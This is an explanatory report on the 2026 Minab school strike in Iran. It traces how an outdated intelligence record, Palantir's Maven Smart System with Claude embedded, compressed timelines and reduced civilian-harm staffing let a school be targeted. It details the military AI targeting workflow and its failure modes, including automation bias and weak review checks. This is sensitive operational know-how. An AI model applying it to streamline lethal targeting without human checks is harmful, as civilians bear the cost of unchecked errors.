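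In the usual account, the building stayed on the target list only because it had once stood inside a base. If the factory label is real, someone must also have decided that the building was a factory, and they may have been wrong even before it became a school. A third person told The Washington Post that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list", which suggests that the entry did not clearly state the reason.

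The age of the information is also uncertain. CNN's sources said it was more than ten years old, but The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. A picture from before mid-2015 could show an ordinary building inside a base, while one from 2019 would show a sports field and painted walls, and an analyst who approved the target from it would have been careless rather than badly informed. Someone may have confused the age of the picture with the age of the analyst's note, which was also about seven years old. The older date fits better with the rest of the evidence, but confirming it would require the file itself.

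If officials reviewed and renewed the entry every few years, the database might have treated it as recent and shown no warning. Both reports can be true only if the warning depended on the date of the underlying intelligence, not the date of the last review. That would be a sensible design, but nobody has described how the warnings worked.

### How old the error is, and what software may have added

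By every published account, the building was wrongly labeled as military before the AI that the United States used in Iran existed, so no AI model used in the war could have given it that label. The 2019 note responded to a label already in the system, and Anthropic did not release Claude until 2023. If the information was more than ten years old in February 2026, it also predates the Pentagon's first work on Maven in 2017.

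This kind of mistake does not require AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was overstretched. The Minab case is very similar, and its planners also trusted another agency's check.

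It is less clear how the old entry got from the database onto the target list for the first day. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and The Washington Post's source did not know whether the school was among them. Many of the campaign's targets came from Israeli intelligence, but two Israeli officials said nobody had discussed this one with their military. If the school had been on CENTCOM's list for years, software had less to do with its selection. If it was a late addition, a person or software searched for targets and picked out an unused entry.

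That could have been Maven, which draws on existing databases to suggest targets. Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site would fit this explanation. But Newser, a news summary site, relays Albergotti's reporting that current AI tools are less involved with fixed military sites of this kind. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless "recommended" means only that Maven displayed an entry already on the list.

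Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more material than human analysts and a simple internet search turned up the school. This is plausible for software connected to the open web and told to check each building, but it is weak evidence about the software CENTCOM had. Maven was in use during the planning and the school's website was online, yet no report describes Maven flagging the target as doubtful.

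An analyst almost certainly noted the changes in a separate tool, as Harici says in its summary of the CNN investigation and as the other reports indicate. The New Arab, summarising the same investigation, writes that "a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes", which could suggest that a program detected the school by itself.

The warnings about old data were correct, while Maven's reported recommendation of the site was wrong. It is not known whether Maven displayed those warnings when it drew on the same records, or whether it presented a ten-year-old entry the same way as one from the previous week. No one has disclosed whether Maven moved the school up or down in its ranking of targets. An officer who saw the entry in the old database would have seen that it needed checking, but one who saw it only in Maven may not have.

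## What the Maven Smart System and Claude do in US targeting

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up Project Maven to train software to pick out cars and people. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In a March 2026 talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said detecting objects had turned out to be the smaller problem, because the staff who received the detections were still planning strikes with whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. The Maven Smart System puts that planning into one program. Stanley said it took seven years to get there.

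### From raw data to damage report

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published the fullest description of the current system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. CENTCOM's version took in 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. Data relevant to a target can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also names classified databases such as the DIA's, which still listed the school as a military site.

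Computer-vision models search the images and video for objects such as vehicles. When a model finds a likely match in a live feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Human analysts are responsible for checking the label. Maven shows the results and its other data on a single map. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that gathering the data took 97 percent of their time, leaving 3 percent for analysis.

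In Stanley's demonstration, a user turns a detection into a proposed target with three mouse clicks. The target then appears on a board with columns for "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". Planners select deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic ones come up during an operation. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target. Analysts have already recorded a site like that, so it can get onto the board without a yellow box.

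Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can also use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. How the software measures importance is not public.

Much more is known about how Maven matches a target with a weapon. It ranks nearby aircraft and other forces by distance, fuel, munitions and time to target. The top choice in Stanley's demonstration could reach its target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that Maven also considers weapon stocks and past results against similar targets, and that it uses "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal claim would matter most if true, but it has little support. Stanley's demonstration had no legal step, and Defense One describes a planning process in which a lawyer advises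 the commander.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that once a person approves a target, Maven can send the target data and the order to fire directly to artillery units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and have studied Maven closely. They say only that a system of this type could have a similar link to the Navy's Tomahawk control software. So Maven's role in artillery fire is not evidence that it prepared the missile flights on 28 February.

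After a strike, users watch the effects through the same video feeds and record the damage. In Stanley's example, the target was more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. According to Klare, the system can review such damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

### How the parts fail

The term "AI targeting" covers programs that make quite different mistakes. An image-recognition model can miss an object or mislabel it, especially when the images differ from its training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes that then has to find them in a desert. Such a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

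The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. It said that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that tested Maven most heavily, correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. The models have had more than two years to improve, and recognising a tank is a different task from working out what a building is for. When Pentagon officials promoted Maven in 2026, they gave figures for its speed and number of users but none for its accuracy.

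A correct detection can still lead to a bad decision, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside it. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), describes a 2019 raid in Syria by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

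Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the military introduced AI, but this does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of American strikes that used its algorithms is still classified.

A database lookup can give a wrong result even when the program works correctly, because it returns whatever somebody stored. Keeping several copies of the data makes errors more likely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staff planning recent air campaigns kept their target lists mostly in Excel and PowerPoint, and that different commands often held different versions. If one command moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from last week's file, the second may still attack it. The two authors favour a shared system for this reason. It would remove stale copies, but an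 error in the shared record would then reach every command using it.

Language models, which work with text, can omit an important line from a summary or invent one, and such errors are harder to notice in a fluent paragraph than a yellow box drawn around the wrong truck. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, similarly says that chatbots' errors can be obvious or hard to detect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit these models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of a document that allies may see. But even an accurate summary will repeat outdated information from the source file.

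### What Claude was reported to do

The claim that Claude picked about 1,000 targets on the first day can be traced to a Washington Post report from the first week of the war. The Post reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, which had Claude embedded in it. It separately reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. The Post attributed its description of Maven's work in Iran to three people familiar with the system, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

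The 1,000 targets were therefore those that American forces hit. Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds. Other outlets confused these details. The Jerusalem Post credited the hundreds of suggestions to Claude itself and cited The Wall Street Journal as the original source. In August The Decoder wrote that Claude had "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", although an earlier article on the same site had distinguished the two numbers.

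On 11 March, The New York Times gave a narrower description, writing that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One also says that Claude makes no direct targeting recommendations. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules, and compares the model to a sophisticated interface. Albergotti's sources described a program that quickly scans and summarises documents.

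These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have suggested hundreds of targets from databases and image detections while Claude summarised the files and answered users' questions. The word "target" causes some of the confusion. A point of interest becomes a target only when somebody nominates it, but a journalist could reasonably describe a list of points of interest as suggested targets. Klare's statement that the combined system generates target lists fits this reading. None of these reports shows that Claude produced coordinates by itself, and databases and geolocated images are much more likely sources of the coordinates.

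Claude may still have done important work. CSIS describes several Maven tools that run on language models, including Maven Threads, which lets staff analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also take in thousands of image detections and find patterns over time. A model that does this influences which places an officer looks at, even if the officer makes every nomination.

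How much Maven depended on Claude is disputed. Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft. Defense One describes it as an add-on, because Maven's damage assessment and data fusion predate large language models. Maven could therefore run without Claude, but that doesn't show how much staff had come to rely on it. Two of the Post's sources said most parts of the military were using Maven and Claude together every day.

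### The dispute over permitted uses

Claude reached classified networks through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024, and CSIS says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic and made deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI. When the Pentagon renegotiated Anthropic's contract, it wanted to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and remove terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The supply chain risk label that followed obliged military contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work, and Trump's order gave federal agencies six months to stop using it.

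Claude stayed in Maven during the war because the military could not remove it at once. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that fitting other models into classified systems took a lot of work.

Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck them down but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). By then, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El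 Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that on 5 October the BBC found that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS the change had not hampered operations. If so, Claude was easier to replace than Michael had suggested. But Sankar had good reason to play down the difficulty, because Palantir sells Maven and says the software works with any model.

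Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that the military's use of Claude had not breached the company's policies. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web objects that he could not know the second without knowing the first. The objection is mostly right, because Amodei can say what his company's policy allows but, like the public, has to rely on the military's word for what happened in the strike.

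According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), Palantir disclaimed responsibility for Maven's data in September, and by November it was selling its software partly as a way to protect civilians.

### Scale and speed

Officials have been much more open about how many targets the military struck. In September, Stanley said that Maven had helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

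| Period | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets struck | CSIS |
| To 11 March | 5,500 targets struck | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets struck | Klare, citing the White House |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 Maven users | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 Maven users | Harper |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 Maven users | Harper |

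The pace of strikes fell after the first day. American forces hit about 410 targets a day from then until 11 March, and about 290 a day over the rest of the 38 days. If the pace had depended on Maven's ability to find targets, it should not have dropped so quickly. The drop is consistent with the use of lists prepared before the war, which the military seems to have worked through fastest at the start. The supply of aircraft and missiles also limits the number of strikes, however many targets a program suggests.

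Maven's contribution to the strikes is hard to measure. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that it showed the target on a map. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure.

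Other claims about speed come from exercises or individual users. In an exercise, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. One targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold increase.

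CSIS argues that targeting can be this fast and still involve careful analysis. Defense One takes the Minab strike as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can check them. The exercise results support CSIS on speed, but they don't settle the argument because none of the figures measures how many targets were wrong. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, said at a Stanford workshop, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

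### One old record on its way through the system

This hypothetical example illustrates how an error can travel through a system like Maven, and is not an account of what happened at Minab. In 2012, an analyst recorded a fuel depot beside a military airfield. A few years later the air force sold the building, which is now a covered market.

The record enters Maven with the site's position and the label "fuel depot". If Maven also receives and displays the record's date, a user can see that the information is old. Otherwise, the depot looks the same as a site that somebody checked yesterday.

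Once the record is on the map, other information could contradict it. The market may have a website, or an analyst may have written a note about the sale. A language model could point a user to either if it is in the system and somebody asks about the site. If the model has only the 2012 file, its summary will describe a fuel depot in clear and confident prose.

Image recognition may not help either. A model that looks for aircraft and vehicles is unlikely to flag a roof. Software that compares old and new satellite pictures could detect the new entrances and the stalls outside, but Albergotti's sources say reviewers commonly request that comparison when they have noticed an anomaly. A reviewer who has missed the changes is therefore unlikely to request the comparison that could reveal them.

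Ranking can then make the mistake more dangerous, because fuel is valuable to an air force and the false label may move the market up the list. Next the software finds a weapon that works well against fuel tanks. CSIS notes that Maven also shows where civilians are, which gives another chance to catch the error if the data are detailed enough to show a crowd at one address. Data for the whole district would show only that people live near an airfield.

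The officer approving the strike now sees a label, a set of coordinates, a high rank and a recommended weapon. They all agree, which looks like confirmation, but they all depend on the same entry from 2012. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less themselves because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The officer would have to open the original record or ask for a recent picture to find the mistake.

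If nobody catches the error, the missile destroys the building and the damage assessment records a success because the target at those coordinates is gone. An analyst watching the video might notice market stalls in the rubble, or ambulances instead of the expected fire engines. That would be too late for the people inside, but it could still prevent a second strike.

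## The human checks between a target list and a strike

Vetting a planned strike includes confirming the target's record, reviewing the strike's legality and getting a commander's approval. Intelligence staff should also look at recent pictures of the site, check it against the no-strike list and study who lives and works nearby. Planners estimate the damage a weapon would do to the surroundings. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US military, divides targeting into six phases, starting with the commander's objectives and ending with an assessment of the results.

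The detailed rules are in a 230-page manual from 2016 that appeared online without explanation, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual includes a sample checklist for developing a target and a separate part on vetting. Nobody has published the file on the school, so outsiders must infer from scattered remarks which checks took place.

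### What each check should have caught

Someone should have confirmed what the building was for. The military still listed it as a factory or part of a naval base, so either nobody checked or the person who did relied on the old record. It is also unclear how certain that person had to be. In *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a classified advisory dated 16 days before the strike, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how confident officers must be in the intelligence before they treat a target as identified. The Joint Staff replied that its task had only been to standardise the vocabulary.

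Recent imagery offered the simplest way to find the mistake. Any recent picture would have shown reviewers the playground, so Albergotti is too generous in writing that, without a comparison of old and new pictures, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Albergotti reports that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. The sky over Minab was clear on the morning of the strike, the Associated Press reported, and The Washington Post describes a satellite image of the undamaged compound from about 10:30, less than an hour before the first missile. Planners could hardly have used a picture taken that late, but satellites had been photographing the compound for years.

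The no-strike list also has to be maintained. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) have separate procedures for identifying a protected place, verifying the list, circulating it and changing a place's status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) later added a passage to their targeting doctrine to clarify how target lists relate to the no-strike list. Nobody has said publicly whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, the building was on both a target list and the no-strike list, and a simple comparison would have shown the conflict.

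Public maps could have helped too. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in March that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. The date is surprisingly early, because satellite images from that year still show the building inside the base. The school may have opened before the wall went up, or the date may be wrong, but the label was there long before the war. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now hope that software will compare targets with services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

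A study of civilian presence covers who will be at a site and when. Planners who thought the building was a factory might have expected some workers, but they had no reason to look up school hours. The school would have been empty at night, so striking at a different hour could have spared the children even with the wrong label. The DoD Inspector General notes that the Pentagon had made the DIA responsible for producing this kind of analysis. This check therefore depended on the same agency whose data labelled the school a military site.

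In a *collateral damage estimate*, planners examine the possible effects of various weapons and recommend ways to reduce the harm, according to Defense Daily. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) put this estimate and the no-strike list under one set of rules. An estimate of harm to a target's surroundings does not protect a school that is itself the target. The estimates for the neighboring buildings were probably wrong too, because they would have counted the school as a military building.

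A lawyer who reviewed the strike would have seen the same label. Attacking a naval building in wartime raises few legal doubts, so even a conscientious lawyer could have approved it. ProPublica reports that Hegseth had fired the military's top lawyers a month after taking office and has called military lawyers "roadblocks". This may have made other lawyers less willing to object, but there is no report that a lawyer questioned this target or that anyone skipped the review.

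The final check is the commander's approval. Some targets also go through a procedure that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) lists as "Sensitive Target Approval and Review". A known school beside a base might have qualified for this review, but a naval workshop probably would not have. The Washington Post could not establish who approved the strike. ProPublica's sources said that Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, but did not say whether this affected the Iranian targets.

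### A shortened timetable

Planners added hundreds of targets in the weeks before the war, and officials have since said there was too little time to check them. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg the failures included compressed targeting timelines, old intelligence and misclassification of the site.

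Much of the pressure came from the size of the opening assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the files for all of them had to be ready at almost the same time. In a campaign that starts slowly, analysts can check the second week's targets during the first. The Washington Post reported on 11 March that the military was bringing in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, but by then it had already hit the school.

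Former members of the Pentagon's civilian harm staff told ProPublica that, under the system they had worked in, planning to protect Iranian civilians would have begun months earlier, when the order to prepare a campaign was probably given. If they are right, time was short partly because this work started late or not at all.

Haste is only a partial explanation, though, because the military had already missed several chances to correct the record in peacetime.

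### What volume does to a fixed staff

The effect of weaker checks is easier to see with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented. The number of wrong strikes depends on three things:

wrong strikes = targets × share of outdated records × share of errors missed

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries on a target list, or 1 percent, are dangerously out of date. If the checks miss 10 percent of these errors, one wrong strike on a civilian site goes ahead. If they miss 50 percent, five do, even though the database is no worse.

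Suppose the review staff has 1,000 working hours in total, however long the target list is. A longer list leaves less time to check each target, and reviewers miss more mistakes when they are rushed.

| Targets | Time for each | Share of errors missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 hours | 5% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 10% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | 25% | 5 |
| 4,000 | 15 minutes | 50% | 20 |

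The list in the last row is eight times as long as the one in the first, but it leads to 80 times as many wrong strikes. The longer list contains more bad entries, and the staff also catches a smaller share of them. Software that finds targets faster will have this effect unless the people checking the targets get more time or better tools.

A fixed staff can catch more bad entries by focusing on those most likely to be wrong. If the database marks 100 of the 1,000 entries as old, and all ten bad ones are among them, reviewers could spend ten hours on each marked entry. They would have to skip the other 900, but that is a much smaller risk than spreading their time evenly. The warnings that commanders bypassed before the war could have been used to sort the list this way.

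More checks help only if they use different information. Two independent reviews that each miss half the errors will together miss a quarter, so adding the second review reduces five wrong strikes to 2.5 on average. If both reviewers read the same outdated file, as may have happened at Minab, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

Nobody knows the real figures. Admiral Cooper told senators in May that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 American strikes, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). That would be a remarkably low error rate, but Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents in Iran, some of which may have been Israeli strikes. When a senator cited reports of hits on 22 schools, Cooper said there was no way to corroborate them, which means the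 military does not know its own error rate.

### The civilian harm programme and its cuts

The Pentagon had been building a staff to do this work. It published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 tasks. The plan followed a New York Times series on deaths from American air strikes and a missile strike in Kabul a year earlier that killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

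Before an attack, the programme's staff would map where civilians lived and moved, and check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards they would help find out what had gone wrong. Some also worked as a *red team*, which looks for errors in a plan by arguing against it. The 2022 plan gave red teams the specific job of preventing the misidentification of targets, and in 2023 the Army reopened a school to train them.

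Hegseth polled the top commanders about cutting the programme soon after he took office. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he offered them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most, and two others rejected all three. CENTCOM pressed to keep its full team of 16 and said it needed at least nine. It warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if the work shrank.

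The cuts went much further than the commanders had wanted. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased report in which the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub near the Pentagon, records its own losses.

| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen | ProPublica |
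| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| CENTCOM team | 16, or 10 in other accounts | 1 | ProPublica and The Intercept |

The two figures for CENTCOM may differ because one counts posts and the other counts people. ProPublica reported in March that the command had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, so more than one person may have been doing the work during the war.

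A May 2026 evaluation by the DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had mostly completed more than half of the plan's objectives by February 2025, but had not fully met any of them by the deadline at the end of September 2025. The steering committee had stopped meeting, and the Army had ended funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the civilian casualty policy that federal law requires, because it lacked many of the people and tools needed to carry it out.

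The inspector general's evaluation ended five months before the strike, so this finding is about the programme and not Minab. Some of the problems it describes began before Hegseth took office. Hiring was slow, the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for the tasks, and testers found the database unusable. Wes Bryant, the former official at the centre who had called the no-strike list out of date, told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down a deliberate attempt to shut the programme. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, but the figures support his account of their scale.

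The Pentagon's main defence is that other rules already protect civilians. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant, and its critics argue that it duplicates the laws of war and the normal targeting procedures. They also say extra oversight could make commanders slower to adapt their operations. Hegseth has promised "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

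In written replies to the DoD Inspector General, the Joint Staff said that the department already complied with federal law. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the department had named a senior official for civilian casualties, as the law requires, and that the centre still had full-time staff. He added that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General answered that the law also requires the official to oversee a working policy.

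At Minab, all the normal checks failed or never happened. A second group looking at the same site is useful in that situation, and the argument that it is redundant depends on the normal checks being reliable. The concern about speed is stronger for a fleeing vehicle than for a building that had been in a database for over a decade.

The programme might not have saved the school. Its staff had not corrected the entry in 2024, when the programme was near full strength. Former members argue, plausibly, that preparations for a war with Iran would have prompted them to look. But commanders who bypassed the database's warnings could have ignored a civilian harm adviser too. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. CENTCOM's memo is the best evidence that the programme would have helped. The staff who wrote it had an interest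 in keeping their colleagues, but they warned of the danger a year before it happened.

Software may make up for some of the lost staff. The centre built a prototype AI assistant for analysing civilian surroundings. It reportedly cut assessment time by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but that figure measures only speed.

In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. The commanders had chosen that share in Hegseth's poll a year earlier, and ProPublica reports that they backed the proposal.

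### Whether anyone could have stopped the afternoon strikes

The checks should continue after the first missile. At Minab, about three hours passed between the strike on the school and the second wave.

Officials may have received several kinds of warning in that time. Videos of smoke rising near a military base in Minab were circulating by noon, The Washington Post reported. They would have looked like a successful attack to anyone who knew the target list. The military's own early evidence of a hit on the site could have been just as misleading, because planners expected a hit on a listed target. But the Iranian reports of a girls' school, from about 1:45, contradicted the list, and someone could have checked them against the coordinates of the morning's strikes within minutes.

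That person would then have needed a way to reach a commander with the authority to stop the attack. It is not known whether CENTCOM had such an arrangement for the first day of the war. The civilian harm advisers would have been the obvious people to put the two in touch, but the command had few of them left. Another command, US Southern Command, had no way to accept documents from Airwars when the group tried to report civilian casualties from the American attack on Venezuela in January, according to The Intercept.

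Officers could have paused the strikes on one town while somebody checked an image, even if they did not believe the Iranian reports. They might reasonably have distrusted them. Governments at war make false claims, and Hegseth said in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. But the buildings would still have been there the next day. A pause could have given the Guard's missile unit time to move its weapons, which was a real military disadvantage, though the base had already been under attack since the morning.

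American forces may have had less time than it appears, because they must have launched the afternoon missiles some time before 2:30. Nobody has published the launch time. If the Iranian reports were the first clear warning, the military had less than 45 minutes to notice them, identify the site and get an order to the ships. Only a command with people watching for such reports could have done this. If somebody had checked the early evidence of a hit on the school's site against a recent image, the military would have had closer to three hours.

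The US military has failed to stop an attack on a protected site before. In 2015 an American gunship fired for more than an hour on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators blamed several human and technical errors that led the crew to mistake the hospital for a Taliban target. Halting the second wave at Minab would have prevented a second attack on the people looking for the children killed in the morning.

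## Whether AI caused the strike

American forces could have made this mistake without AI. An outdated record and missed human checks are enough to explain it, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade happened in much the same way in 1999. It is unclear how much the software contributed. If CENTCOM had planned the first day of the war with the databases and spreadsheets it used before Maven, we don't know whether the school would still have been on the target list, or whether anyone would have been more likely to remove it.

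*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the public debate for asking only whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make military and legal judgments. There are four main possibilities, and each would leave different evidence.

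| What software did | What would have to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the building as a new target | Nobody had recorded the building as a military site before Maven proposed it | A nomination in Maven's logs with no older entry behind it |
| Carried forward a wrong record | Maven took the old entry from a database and offered it as a valid target | The entry as it appeared on users' screens |
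| Led people to skip checks | Staff would have looked harder at the site if they had not had Maven | Review times, and testimony from the reviewers |
| Made no difference | The same people would have approved the same building for the first day anyway | A strike plan from before Maven that includes it |

These possibilities overlap. Maven could have passed on the old record and also made people less careful with it. It could also have passed on the record without making a difference, if an officer with a spreadsheet would have done the same.

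### A new target or an old record

Some articles imply that software found the target by itself. The British magazine Prospect says that Maven generated the military targets in Iran. Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" and that human supervision was inadequate, and attributes this to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment. This claim is shaky because other reports on the early findings blamed old data, and Klare says in the same passage that AI's role in the strike is unclear. A list that software compiles from old database entries could also be called AI-generated.

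Image recognition can fail badly. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its output showed 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and said the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data.

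A failure like this doesn't fit what happened at Minab. The sky was clear that morning, and the DIA's data had listed the building as military for years. Software could have picked it as a new target only by ignoring that entry, analyzing the building from scratch and making the same mistake, which is very unlikely.

It is much more likely that Maven passed on the old record. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Erfan reports that Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true in the narrow sense that the program retrieved and displayed the entry without malfunctioning.

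Maven's involvement alone would not show that it contributed to this error. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus states that the software supported almost all American strikes in Iran. If so, it also supported thousands of strikes on sites that really were military. Investigators would need to find something Maven did to the entry, such as hiding the entry's age or ranking it above better-checked targets.

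### Whether speed led people to skip checks

Maven reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. That should leave more time for checking the targets, so faster list-making doesn't necessarily mean that people had less time to check them.

An invented example shows when the opposite happens. A team has 12 hours before an attack. Without software, it spends ten hours compiling 100 targets and two hours checking them, or 72 seconds each. With software, it compiles the same 100 targets in ten minutes and has about seven minutes to check each one. But if a commander sees how fast the software is and asks for 1,000 targets, the team has about 43 seconds to check each one, even if compiling the longer list still takes only ten minutes.

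Whether AI caused the Minab strike therefore depends largely on why the target list was so long. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the pace followed an order, given in the final days of February, for an extensive assault. Maven probably made it feasible to hit more than 1,000 targets on the opening day, but people decided to attempt it. If they would have ordered an assault that large without Maven, staff would have had even less time for checks.

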